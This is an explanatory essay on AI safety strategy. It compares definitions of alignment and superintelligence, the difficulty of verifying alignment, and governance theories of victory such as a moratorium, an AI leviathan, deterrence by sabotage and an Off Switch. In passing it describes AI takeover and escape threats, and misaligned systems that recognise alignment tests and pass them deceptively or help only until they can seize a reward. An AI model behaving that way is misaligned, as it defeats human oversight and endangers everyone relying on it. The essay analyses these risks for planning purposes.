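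Intent alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for what Carlsmith counts as a solution. A superintelligence that would escape if it could, but does useful work because it can't, may be part of such a solution without being intent aligned. An intent-aligned system could still fail on Safety through a well-intentioned mistake.

The definition does not specify why the system is trying to help its user. One AI might do so because it shares the user's aims, and another because it expects something in return. The two would behave alike until the second could take its reward without the user's help. This difference matters to a planner who expects AI systems to gain power over time.

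It is also unclear whose wishes an AI must follow to be aligned. Within a few sentences of the AXRP interview, Christiano moves from what "you" want, to what "we" want, to an AI working against humanity. The difference hardly matters for an assistant that books flights, but for a superintelligence it determines whether a system that obeys a dictator counts as aligned.

### What humanity would want on reflection

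Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a very different answer to the question of whose wishes count. He proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that the first superintelligence should act on the wishes of humankind as a whole, corrected for ignorance and other failings.

Yudkowsky describes extrapolating a person's volition as working out what that person would want with more knowledge, more time to think, and a character closer to the one they wish they had. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but not really help him. Yudkowsky also wants the prediction to include how people would influence one another, since nobody grows up in isolation.

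The AI then looks for wishes that cohere. It considers how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people share it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic to predict, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky intends the procedure only as a starting point, which could be replaced if people's extrapolated wishes are for something else.

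This end state is unusual because it specifies who decides and how, but not what the resulting world looks like. Its main attraction is that people who disagree about the good life might still agree on the procedure. Yudkowsky imagines terrorists who are writing a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a mistake. He would advise them not to write their own beliefs into it, and he concludes that he should not write in his own either. If everyone thought this way, they would have less reason to fight over who builds the system.

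He concedes that the programmers' choice of method could still make a huge difference to the result. The method also has to start with somebody's wishes. He starts with those of the billions of people alive today and lets their extrapolated wishes determine whether chimpanzees should count.

Checking the result is harder still. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He is certain that something in any good future would horrify people today, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. If he is right, the judge's horror would be only weak evidence that something had gone wrong. He suggests that the AI should first be shown to be better than its programmers at checking whether such an AI works sensibly, but the difficulty would then be in verifying that it is.

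In his notes, Carlsmith questions whether anyone needs to extrapolate volition. An AI that answered questions honestly would probably be enough if people could make other systems' actions depend on its answers, because they could ask it the questions that extrapolation was meant to settle.

### Proof before use

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* that if AI is going to exceed human abilities, it has to be provably beneficial. He wants developers to build systems whose safety follows from their design, without any need for testing. He objects to the phrase "making AI safe" because it suggests that safety researchers fix a system after someone else has finished it, which he compares to trying to make an alien spaceship safe after it has landed.

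His main proposal is the assistance game, a mathematical problem in which a machine has to act in people's interests without knowing exactly what those interests are. This uncertainty gives the machine reason to defer to people, to leave alone the parts of the world whose desired state it doesn't know, and to let people switch it off. Russell thinks it is possible to prove, under certain assumptions, that people will be happy with the result. That result depends heavily on the assumptions. Real people act irrationally and change their preferences, sometimes because somebody manipulates them, and many people and machines would be involved at once. He says these problems still need work. Researchers have had some success with an assistant in the video game Minecraft that infers what a player is building and helps.

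In the same talk he says that "safe" is too general to define, because it depends on context and culture, so it would be hard to require a proof of safety. He instead proposes red lines, which would require developers to prove that their system will not, for instance, copy itself without permission, break into other computers or advise terrorists on biological weapons. This is a much weaker standard than "provably beneficial", because a system that never crossed a red line could still give terrible advice or help somebody win a rigged election.

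AI labs also write documents, sometimes called constitutions or model specs, that set out how their systems should behave, and a planner could define alignment as following such a document. Carlsmith describes a hypothetical document that, read literally, tells an AI to lie about its safety when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it. The document's writers never considered this case, so it is unclear whether an AI that lied would be doing what they intended. Carlsmith thinks such gaps usually matter less than flagrant cases, because almost any writer would reject a clause that implied killing everyone. That seems right for preventing disaster, but it doesn't help decide who should write the document.

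| Standard | Aligned to whom | At what ability | Shown how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's solution | Whoever can use the agents | At least minimal superintelligence | Not required |
| Intent alignment | "You" or "we" | Any | Not specified |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone alive, after extrapolation | Superintelligence | Checks better than the programmers' own, perhaps with a Last Judge |
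| Russell's guarantees | Humans, with conflicts between them unresolved | Beyond human | Mathematical proof |
| Following a written document | Whoever writes it | Any | Comparing behaviour with the text |

### How able a superintelligence has to be

Carlsmith uses "superintelligence" in much the usual sense, for AI that is "vastly" better than human experts at basically every task where that is possible, which it isn't in tic-tac-toe. A "minimal" superintelligence only just meets this definition, while a "maximal" one is as powerful as technology could make it. Yudkowsky thought "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" was a more accurate name for what he had in mind, and that phrase doesn't compare the system with people. Russell speaks more loosely of systems that exceed human capabilities.

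Other thresholds depend on the world around the system. Christiano's 2023 forecasts concern "powerful AI", which makes human labour obsolete, and Scott Alexander's point of no return comes when people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Carlsmith's notes describe a similar condition, in which AI systems are able to take over and people are safe only if the systems choose not to.

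These thresholds could be years apart. "Vastly" has no sharp boundary, so the clairvoyant of the clarity test would have to ask how much better is enough. Uneven abilities are a bigger problem, because an AI that outclassed everyone at hacking and persuasion but was mediocre at mathematics might be able to take over without being superintelligent by Carlsmith's definition. If a plan required evidence of alignment "before superintelligence", the evidence could arrive too late. A planner can avoid this by tying the requirement to particular abilities, such as the ability to escape from a developer's computers.

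A definition that sets a minimum for every task also excludes some things that outperform individual people. Carlsmith says companies and countries are already superintelligent, but only in a limited way. He cites Yudkowsky's example that in 2000, neither Microsoft nor Brazil could have played Go against the champion Lee Sedol much better than its best single player.

### Being aligned and being shown to be aligned

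Carlsmith writes in his notes that solving the problem doesn't strictly require verification, because the systems have to be safe and useful but nobody has to know that they are. He adds that verification still matters a great deal, though not in the form of a proof or guarantee.

An end state can leave out verification, since people may reach a safe outcome by luck. Alignment might be necessary on every pathway a planner accepts, which would make it a strict milestone. But planners also use milestones to decide whether to take the next step, and they can base that decision only on what they know. Engineers can follow an instruction to connect a system to the power grid once independent assessors have accepted specified evidence, but not an instruction to connect it once it is aligned. The smallpox campaign likewise waited for certification that the disease was absent, even in places where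 it had long been gone.

An aligned system may fail a badly designed alignment test, and a misaligned one may pass. Suppose that half of the systems a developer might produce are aligned, and that every aligned system passes the test. If misaligned systems pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability of alignment from 50% to about 91%. If misaligned systems learn to recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it only to about 53%. The test would then be almost uninformative, and the developer might not notice the change.

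Tests may stop being useful when planners need them most. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains that people can find and correct a system's mistakes when they can read a record of what it did and judge it directly. When a system is smarter than its overseers, the record may be too complex to follow and the faults too subtle to see, so the overseers have no reliable answer to check it against.

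Carlsmith's notes distinguish verifying an output directly from verifying the process that produced it. Anyone can confirm two proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them, whoever suggested them, but judging a military plan may require knowing whether the planner is trustworthy. As systems improve, inspecting the output becomes less reliable, at least with present methods. The notes suggest extending trust in stages, starting from what people can already check. Some intermediate goals in Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, such as better AI transparency, could help.

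### Milestones from two of the standards

In Carlsmith's end state, somebody can safely use a superintelligent agent. For that to happen, somebody must first have built one, and no rival's less careful system can have caused a loss of control. The agent must prefer doing the task as asked to its other options, because of either its motives or restrictions on what it can do. It must also be willing to help keep its successors safe.

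In Russell's end state, computers run only software that comes with a proof. He suggests proof-carrying code, a 1990s technique in which the hardware checks a program's proof before running it. Before that can happen, manufacturers have to build such hardware, and software makers have to stop their products from running on anything else, so that users have a reason to switch. Governments have to define red lines precisely enough for machines to detect violations, and make developers responsible for the proof. Developers need systems whose structure they can analyse. Russell thinks they cannot make high-confidence statements about the systems they now build, so they would have to change technical direction.

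| | Carlsmith's solution | Russell's guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Must someone build a superintelligence? | Yes | No |
| Who has to meet the standard? | At least one developer | Everyone whose software runs |
| What must hold inside the system? | It is safe and useful, given the options it has | People can analyse its structure and prove what it will not do |
| What evidence must exist before use? | None | A proof that it will not cross the red lines |
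| What must happen elsewhere? | No rival causes a loss of control first | Laws and hardware enforce the proof |

A developer who used present methods, skipped verification and happened to build a safe superintelligence would have reached Carlsmith's end state but broken Russell's rule. Conversely, Russell describes "formal oracles", systems that only choose the next valid step in a mathematical argument. He thinks they would be reasonably easy to prove safe and could still be very valuable. A world that stopped at formal oracles would satisfy his rule but would not have solved the problem in Carlsmith's sense.

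Outsiders could check several of Russell's milestones today, such as whether a law requires a proof or a chip refuses to run software without one. These may also be the harder milestones to reach, since he describes companies as extremely reluctant to accept any enforceable regulation. For Carlsmith's solution, an outsider could check who had built what, but not whether the agent was safe to use. A planner who adopts his definition therefore has to decide separately what evidence of safety would be enough and who would assess it.

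## How opposed strategies can claim the same goal

A government that wants existential security from AI could ban the most capable systems, build the first one itself and use it to stop everyone else, or speed up the technologies that protect people from such systems. Convergence Analysis discusses all three of these theories of victory and gives them the same goal of making existential risk from AI negligible while keeping humanity's options open.

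The strategy in a theory of victory has to be plausible and tell people what to do. An unforeseen technical barrier might stop AI progress for good, but nobody can work towards one, so Convergence Analysis doesn't count such luck as a theory of victory. The strategy should also work whether powerful AI arrives soon or late, and whether alignment is easy or hard. Convergence Analysis expects a good theory to be a set of conditional plans, with different end states and strategies for different scenarios.

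### Three theories of victory

Under a moratorium, states agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold indefinitely. Convergence Analysis thinks this would require, at a minimum, strong international institutions that control access to compute, the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI systems. Yudkowsky proposed a strict version in an essay for *Time*. He would cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lower the cap as training becomes more efficient, and make no exception for militaries. He also thinks states should be willing to use airstrikes to destroy forbidden data centres in countries outside the agreement.

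A moratorium also needs a trigger. Parikh, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, suggests a serious warning shot or an agreed threshold of unacceptable risk. AI would have to progress slowly enough for governments to react, but not so gradually that people got used to each new danger. The end state is easy to describe, since the dangerous systems would not exist, but it may be hard to maintain. Every country would have reason to fear that a rival was cheating, and all would be giving up some benefits of more advanced AI.

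Another strategy is to build an "AI leviathan", Convergence Analysis's term for one reliably controlled AI, or an agency equipped with one, that can stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The first developer could impose it, or several states could set it up together. Bertrand Russell suggested something similar in 1945, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He thought the United States could insist that every country outside a close alliance with it disarm, and could win one or two short wars if necessary.

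Convergence Analysis says that a leviathan isn't worth building if the first system is more likely to pursue harmful goals than a moratorium is to succeed without it. This rule compares the wrong probabilities. Suppose the system has a 40% chance of pursuing harmful goals and the moratorium has a 30% chance of holding. A planner following the rule would reject the leviathan, even though it would work 60% of the time and the moratorium only 30%. If the two failures are equally bad, the planner should compare the chances of success. A failed moratorium may well be less bad, because somebody could still build a safe system afterwards.

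The other danger is lock-in. If the leviathan's builders made a mistake, people might never be able to correct it. Samuel Hammond, who wrote a series of essays on the idea, argues for a "bounded leviathan" that people could still control. But a bounded leviathan might be worse at enforcement, and malicious or unwise people might gain control of it.

Defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, means developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Governments would fund work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI safety, and might ban some offensive technologies. In the end state, dangerous uses of AI exist, but defences stay ahead of them. The two kinds of technology can be hard to tell apart. An AI that finds software flaws, for example, helps both companies trying to fix them and criminals trying to exploit them. Convergence Analysis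 suggests that defensive acceleration might work better alongside something like a moratorium than on its own.

A moratorium succeeds only if nobody builds superintelligence, while a leviathan probably requires somebody to build it. Convergence Analysis asks organisations to state which theory they prefer, because they may be working against one another without realising it. It doesn't choose between the theories itself.

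### Where four scenarios and a standoff end

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and ask what a successful end state would be for each.

- **Off Switch and Halt:** states build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere, which is the Off Switch. At some point they use it to halt the most advanced AI development, perhaps for decades.
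- **US National Project:** the American government races to build superintelligence and gain control over AI development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch:** governments mostly leave decisions to AI companies, much as they do now.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** states keep one another's AI projects slow by threatening to disrupt them.

Barnett and Scher favour the Off Switch and Halt, but list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. The Halt would last until the field had "justified confidence" that AI development could resume without catastrophic risk, and they largely leave what follows to be decided later. The National Project they describe would end with the United States using an aligned superintelligence to stop rival projects, and perhaps forcing other countries into a US-led order. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agenda adds that even this victory would not last, because the AI systems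 would end up with the power.

"AI Governance to Avoid Extinction" reports no credible account of how Light-Touch could remain stable, since governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. Sabotage might require so much mutual monitoring that it would resemble an Off Switch. None of the four scenarios therefore has a complete end state, and even the Halt, which comes closest, is a period of waiting.

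In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) defend a version of the sabotage scenario that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. A state that made a bid for AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to corrupt its training runs, attack its data centres' cooling or power supply, or even fire missiles at them. Rivals would have a motive for sabotage because a state that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate everyone else.

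Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation of the leading powers. They reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger it, and because a treaty without verification could not be enforced. They reject an American project to monopolise superintelligence because China would act against it. They also want to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to compete economically through AI.

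As an end state, however, MAIM is poorly specified. Hendrycks and colleagues call it potentially stable and say it may produce a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, but they do not say for how long or what should happen in the meantime. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress permanently rather than slow it. Like nuclear deterrence, MAIM depends on the powers behaving rationally. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and want to stop rogue regimes from acquiring large numbers of chips.

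### Whether ideas from war carry over

Some critics object that theories of victory do not transfer from war to AI. Military planners learn from wars that others lost, but no society has been through the arrival of superintelligence, so people planning for AI have no failures to study. Victory in war also tends to come when an opponent gives up, and AI risk may never have such a moment.

The objection does not defeat the concept, which requires only an end state and a way to reach it. The energy plan for Zealand had both and did not require anyone to be defeated. The objection is more convincing against strategies borrowed from military history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how researchers have adapted models of arms races, deterrence and non-proliferation, replacing control of nuclear materials with control of chips.

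Convergence Analysis lists several differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI has peaceful uses that nuclear weapons lack, so states would want to develop it even if they had no enemies. Thieves can also copy a trained model far more easily than a bomb. Both differences make a moratorium harder than nuclear non-proliferation. But a state that builds superintelligence may lose control of it and endanger itself, which gives it a reason for restraint that nuclear powers never had.

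Deterrence changes the most when carried over from nuclear weapons to AI. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is unmistakable. A state that threatens to sabotage AI has to find its rival's project, judge how dangerous it is, and disable it before the rival finishes. Suppose noticing and disabling a project takes six months, and the rival needs two years from the first visible sign to gain a decisive advantage. The saboteur then has 18 months to spare. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI systems doing their own AI research might compress a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, the two years would shrink to about ten weeks, and the sabotage would come too late. States could strike before such research began, but they would be attacking projects that looked much like ordinary ones.

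### Steps that help one strategy and harm another

A planner can list what each strategy needs before it reaches its end state. Light-Touch isn't in the table because it consists largely of not taking steps. Defensive acceleration is one proposal for making Light-Touch safer.

| Strategy | What it needs first |
|---|---|
| Moratorium, or Off Switch and Halt | Agreement among the leading states, records of where advanced chips are, ways to verify compliance, a response to cheating |
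| Single AI built by one state | A lasting lead, protection against theft and sabotage, an aligned system, a way to turn it into control over rivals |
| Single AI built jointly | Agreement on who builds it and whose interests it serves, an aligned system |
| Defensive acceleration | Money for protective technologies, a way to tell them from dangerous ones, limits on the dangerous ones |
| Deterrence | Rivals able to see and disable one another's projects, well-understood steps of escalation, no large stocks of chips in rogue hands |

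Some of these requirements are incompatible, so a government cannot hedge by pursuing all of the strategies at once.

| Step | Strategy it helps | Strategy it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the American lead | Single AI built by the United States | Deterrence |
| Fortify data centres against other states | Single AI built by one state | Deterrence |
| Let rivals monitor one another's projects | Moratorium, deterrence | Single AI built by one state |
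| Agree on a lasting ceiling on capabilities | Moratorium | Single AI, whoever builds it |
| Build the first superintelligence | Single AI, whoever builds it | Moratorium |

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree formally not to fortify data centres. They compare fortified data centres to missile defences, which the superpowers limited by treaty in 1972 because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. But for a government trying to build superintelligence before anyone else, fortification is an obvious precaution.

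Strategies conflict in a similar way about America's lead over China in AI. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare nine visions for getting through the transition to powerful AI. The visions differ in how much governments intervene, how centralised AI development becomes and how states deal with one another. Delaney and colleagues subjectively rate each one red, yellow or green for its feasibility and for its effect on three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war arising from competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. They conclude that a larger American lead looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power.

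*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a possible way around this conflict, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their existence, even if its AI systems allowed it to overpower them. That might let it keep its lead without provoking an attack. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave. But current training methods sometimes fail to make systems behave as intended, and nobody has yet solved all the technical problems of proving to another country how a system will behave. A strategy that combines a lead with credible restraint therefore includes a difficult milestone that neither a plain race nor a plain balance requires.

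### Which strategies survive a fixed goal

Convergence Analysis allows existential security to last either indefinitely or only while people plan the future. If the planner requires it to last indefinitely, deterrence no longer qualifies unless it leads to something else, and a moratorium or defensive acceleration would have to work indefinitely too. A leviathan could meet the condition on risk, but it would fail the condition on keeping options open if nobody could change it.

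If the planner instead needs the end state to last 30 years, deterrence may qualify. If the standoff has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, and a breakdown is always catastrophic, it has about a 74% chance of lasting 30 years, so the risk of catastrophe is still not negligible. For a 95% chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be below about 0.17%. The planner could no longer rule out deterrence by definition, but would need a reason to think it was that reliable.

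The choice of dangers matters as much as the duration. Barnett and Scher rate their scenarios on four of them.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

A planner can use these ratings to see which scenarios would remain under different versions of the goal.

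| What the planner requires | Scenarios that remain |
|---|---|
| Low risk of misuse | Off Switch, National Project, Sabotage |
| No high risk of loss of control | Off Switch, Sabotage |
| No high risk of war | Off Switch, Light-Touch |
| No high risk on any of the four | Off Switch |
| Low risk on all four | None |

"Safe from AI" could refer to any of several risks. Someone who cares mainly about terrorists getting dangerous models could use MIRI's own ratings to defend the National Project, while someone who cares mainly about war could reject it in favor of Light-Touch. The strictest version of the goal excludes even Barnett and Scher's preferred scenario, because they think a Halt carries some risk of locking in bad conditions. MIRI's summary, however, describes that risk as relatively low if countries build the Off Switch together.

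The ratings are the judgement of people who openly favour one of the options. They also cover only what happens if a scenario comes about, not how likely it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt to build an Off Switch has a 20% chance of success and leaves a 5% risk of catastrophe if it succeeds, while an attempt at deterrence has a 60% chance of success and leaves a 25% risk. If either attempt fails, the world returns to Light-Touch, with a 50% risk. The total risk is 41% for the Off Switch and 35% for deterrence, so deterrence would be the safer choice even though a successful Off Switch would be the better outcome. Fixing the goal establishes which outcomes count as success, but the planner still needs estimates of the odds to decide which one to attempt.

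### Disagreements about facts

Many advocates of opposed strategies might say they want the same thing and disagree only about how the world works. A good deal of evidence supports this. Delaney and colleagues trace the differences between their nine visions to empirical questions, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between states. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares cooperative development, a race for strategic advantage and a global moratorium according to how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard alignment is. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI after interviews with senior national security leaders, conclude that AI's future is uncertain enough to allow radically different and often incompatible views of the security landscape.

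Other disagreements are about how bad a given outcome would be. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, and whether it does depends crucially on how bad the state thinks losing control of a superintelligence would be. A much simpler calculation than the paper's shows why. Let V be the value of winning the race, L the harm from losing control, and p the chance of losing control. If the alternative is that every state holds back and nobody gains or loses, racing is worthwhile only if (1 − p)V is greater than pL. With p at 10%, a state should hold back if L is more than nine times V.

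Two officials could agree on the 10% and both want "a secure country". One thinks losing control would mean an economic crisis, and puts L at twice V. The other thinks it would mean extinction, and puts L at a thousand times V. They will recommend opposite policies, and specifying what the country must be secure from would show them why.

A planner can tell disagreements about facts from disagreements about goals by asking both sides to assume the same facts, for instance that alignment turns out to be easy and the United States is two years ahead. If they then recommend the same strategy, they had been disagreeing about facts, and if they don't, they probably want different futures. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* describes some futures that would conflict even if everyone agreed on the forecasts, including a world of helpful AI assistants, a world of autonomous AI systems, and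 a world that never builds transformative AI.

### Objectives that nearly every strategy shares

Some planners sensibly respond by looking for steps that help whichever strategy turns out to be right. Delaney and colleagues find that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in almost all of their nine visions. If thieves can easily steal the most capable models, a moratorium, a national lead and a standoff between great powers will all be harder to maintain. Convergence Analysis suggests raising public awareness of AI risk and strengthening the organisations that work on AI governance. Barnett and Scher say that research on preventing the spread of AI technology, and on measuring what different developers can do, would help both a National Project and an Off Switch.

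Deterrence requires developers to be secure against terrorists and criminals, but not so secure that rival states cannot see or disrupt their projects. Hendrycks and colleagues write that one undiscovered flaw in Slack or iPhone software would be enough to spy on the AI projects of most companies. Their regime partly depends on such flaws, so it could weaken as security improves. *Against racing to AGI* argues that large projects may become much harder to attack as governments take their security more seriously.

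Suppose security is rated on a scale where level 1 keeps out lone hackers, level 2 organised criminals, level 3 most states and level 4 the most capable states. A national project would need level 4, while deterrence would work at level 2 or 3 and fail at level 4. Supporters of both strategies would back a company's move from level 1 to level 2, and probably to level 3. A move to level 4 would divide them, because they had all asked for "better security" without agreeing on how much.

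Shared objectives can settle what to do first, especially when the present situation falls short of what every strategy requires. Pursuing them also leaves more options for later. However, they do not settle how far to go, or what to do when a shared objective competes for money with something only one strategy needs. Agreeing on them also does not mean that anyone will reach an acceptable end state. A government could secure its laboratories, measure its rivals' capabilities and educate the public, and still have to choose between widening its lead and preserving a balance, when it might have less time to decide.

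Whether an objective counts as shared also depends on who chose the visions being compared. Delaney and colleagues chose visions that address takeover, war and concentrated power. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hands-off strategy whose supporters want companies to keep releasing advanced models openly, so those supporters would see little point in protecting the models from theft.

Planners can also test policies against different futures instead of different strategies. CFG, a European think tank, selected twenty policy options that perform well across all five of its AI scenarios. Its aim in each scenario was to strengthen Europe's strategic position. A policy that passes this test is robust to surprises, but someone with a different aim might not want it in any of those scenarios.

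### The case for leaving the goal vague

Specifying the end state may break up a coalition, a risk that planners who value precision can overlook. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases where people agree on a decision without agreeing on the principles behind it. Judges can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and citizens can support a law to protect wildlife whether they care about the animals or about tourism. People can likewise have different reasons for signing the same open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

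The Off Switch is a deliberate attempt at such an agreement. Barnett and Scher say that building it does not require everyone to agree about the risks. People who fear extinction could support it as a way to stop dangerous projects, and those who doubt that danger could support it as protection against terrorism or the spread of dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Scher even consider it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop AI development if it decides to.

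The argument for a vague goal depends on several premises:

- The parties really do agree on the next step, and not only on its name.
- A debate about the end state would cost more than it settled.
- The step is worth taking whichever end state turns out to be right.
- The parties can choose the end state later, and the step won't have made the choice for them.

The Off Switch arguably meets the second premise, since states may take decades to agree on whether to build superintelligence, and the infrastructure itself could take years. It does less well on the others. A government trying to win the race has a reason to oppose an Off Switch, because other states could use it against its own project. Barnett and Scher also admit that somebody could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, though they think careful design and multilateral enforcement would reduce the danger. Building one would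 also make it much easier to choose a halt later, so someone who thinks a halt would be a disaster has grounds to oppose building it.

Agreement on a goal is most fragile when the parties have to use the institutions they have built together. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares MIRI's view of the future with those of the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harms of AI to marginalised communities. MIRI puts human survival first. Andreessen wants growth and regards regulation as an obstacle to it. DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful technology even when it is technically feasible. All three could say that they want AI to serve humanity. MIRI and DAIR might even back the same law allowing a public body to stop an AI system, but MIRI would want the body to stop a training run that could lead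 to superintelligence, while DAIR might want it to stop a surveillance tool already in use. The coalition would have left the choice between them to whichever official ran the body.

Vagueness can also favour whoever is already ahead. If a treaty only commits states to developing AI "safely" and sets no limits, the leading developers can carry on as before and claim to comply. Nearly every government ratified the UN climate convention, but they could still disagree about how fast to cut emissions.

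Leaving the goal vague therefore works best for a limited, reversible step that means the same thing to everyone involved, such as reporting where large stocks of AI chips are. It works badly for steps that someone has to keep interpreting, and worse for irreversible ones, such as building the first superintelligence. A coalition that builds an Off Switch could keep its reasons vague and still write down who may use the switch, on what evidence, and when the members will meet to decide what comes next.

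A planner inside the coalition can be more precise in private. Convergence Analysis asks organisations to make their theories of victory public only "when appropriate", so an organisation can have a precise end state and still sign a document that doesn't mention it. It can then use that end state to judge when a compromise would help rival strategies more than its own. If it supports deterrence, for example, it can back a law on laboratory security as long as the law doesn't require protection against the most capable states.

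## Aiming for an intermediate state of society

A coalition that keeps its goal vague has put off choosing an end state. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes doing this deliberately and aiming instead for a society that is in a good position to choose. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research group where he works, he calls such a society a viatopia and defines it as an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future looks like. He compares it to the higher ground that lost hikers climb to see where to go. Similarly, a teenager with no idea what career to pursue can be fairly sure that a good education will help.

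James Brobin's *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (2026), which covers an earlier series of MacAskill's essays, reproduces a calculation that explains why MacAskill wants more than survival. Raising the value of the future, given survival, from 10% to 12.5% of its potential would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. The figures imply an 80% chance of survival, since 80% of 12.5% and 100% of 10% are both 10%. According to Brobin, MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against this outlook is that people know much less about how to improve the future than about how to protect it.

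"Viatopia" provisionally lists what such a society would have. Half of the list is "societal primary goods", which help a society whatever future its people are aiming for. MacAskill adapts the term from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for the things rational people want whatever else they want. The other half is conditions that help a society steer.

| Societal primary goods | Conditions for steering |
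|---|---|
| Material abundance | A wide variety of futures remains possible |
| Scientific knowledge and technological capability | People are able and motivated to reflect on their values |
| Ability to avoid war and other competition that leaves everyone worse off | Better arguments win over time in collective deliberation |
| Ability to gain from trade | Decision procedures help people get what they value |
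| Very low catastrophic risk | Nobody can easily overturn these arrangements |

The idea grew out of the long reflection that MacAskill and Toby Ord had promoted, in which humanity, once safe from calamity, would debate what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one candidate for viatopia. He no longer assumes it would be long, because superintelligent AI could do a lot of thinking quickly. Stefan Torges's Forethought essay *How long is the long reflection?* (2026) has the subtitle "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming," which suggests he is less sure that the process can be hurried.

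MacAskill's argument has three premises:

- People have always been wrong about what a perfect society looks like, and people today probably are too.
- Solving the most urgent problems one at a time gives no way to set priorities when many huge problems arrive together.
- People can recognise a good intermediate position without knowing the destination.

### Old utopias as evidence

Plato's ideal city in the *Republic* censors its poets, and its rulers secretly rig the lottery that decides who has children with whom. MacAskill expects any utopia designed today, including any he might design himself, to look just as bad to later generations. In 2025 he told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

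The record is less one-sided if it includes more modest goals. Campaigners in the eighteenth century wanted to end legal slavery, and the World Health Organization wanted to eradicate smallpox. Both goals are still widely seen as good. Each is a single condition that a huge range of societies could meet, whereas Plato described a whole way of life. The evidence therefore supports distrust of complete pictures, but it is weaker against the kind of end state that The Natural Step recommends, which sets a few principles and leaves the rest open. A planner could be certain that a good future contains no slavery and uncertain about nearly everything else.

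The premise also assumes that later generations, which MacAskill calls "more-enlightened", judge better than earlier ones. If moral opinions change without improving, a plan from 2026 isn't wrong just because people in 2200 would dislike it. If later opinions do count, his own list is open to the same doubt, since somebody in 2200 might find "material abundance" a peculiar thing to have wanted. He can reply that the list is provisional, but that defence works only while people can still revise whatever they have built from it.

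### One problem at a time

The main alternative to utopian planning comes from Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper's "utopian engineer" believes that rational action has to start from an ultimate aim, so he draws up a blueprint of the ideal society before working out the means. This closely resembles backcasting. Popper objected that rebuilding a whole society takes so long that the ideal may change before anyone reaches it, and that it requires a powerful central authority, which will tend to ignore complaints. He also thought people had no rational method for settling disputes about ultimate aims, so they would be tempted to settle them by force.

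Popper's "piecemeal engineer" looks for and fights the greatest and most urgent evils. He reforms one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance, because a failed reform of that size does limited damage and people can correct it. Popper also thought people would agree more easily about existing evils than about an ideal. The futurist Kevin Kelly calls a similar idea protopia.

MacAskill sees a lot of merit in the piecemeal approach but thinks it cannot answer a question like whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow down to invest in wisdom and security. When he made this argument on 80,000 Hours in February 2026, the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that if AI might kill everyone soon, that is an urgent problem too. MacAskill replied that this risk is harder to evaluate than deaths already happening, and that the piecemeal approach has no way of comparing the two.

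That answer seems too strong. To rank two problems, a planner needs a common measure for them, and she can have one without a destination. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. If advanced AI ended all death as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths, or 0.75% of everyone alive. A delay that lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points would therefore save more lives than it lost. Somebody who cared only about people alive today could do this calculation without considering the long-term future.

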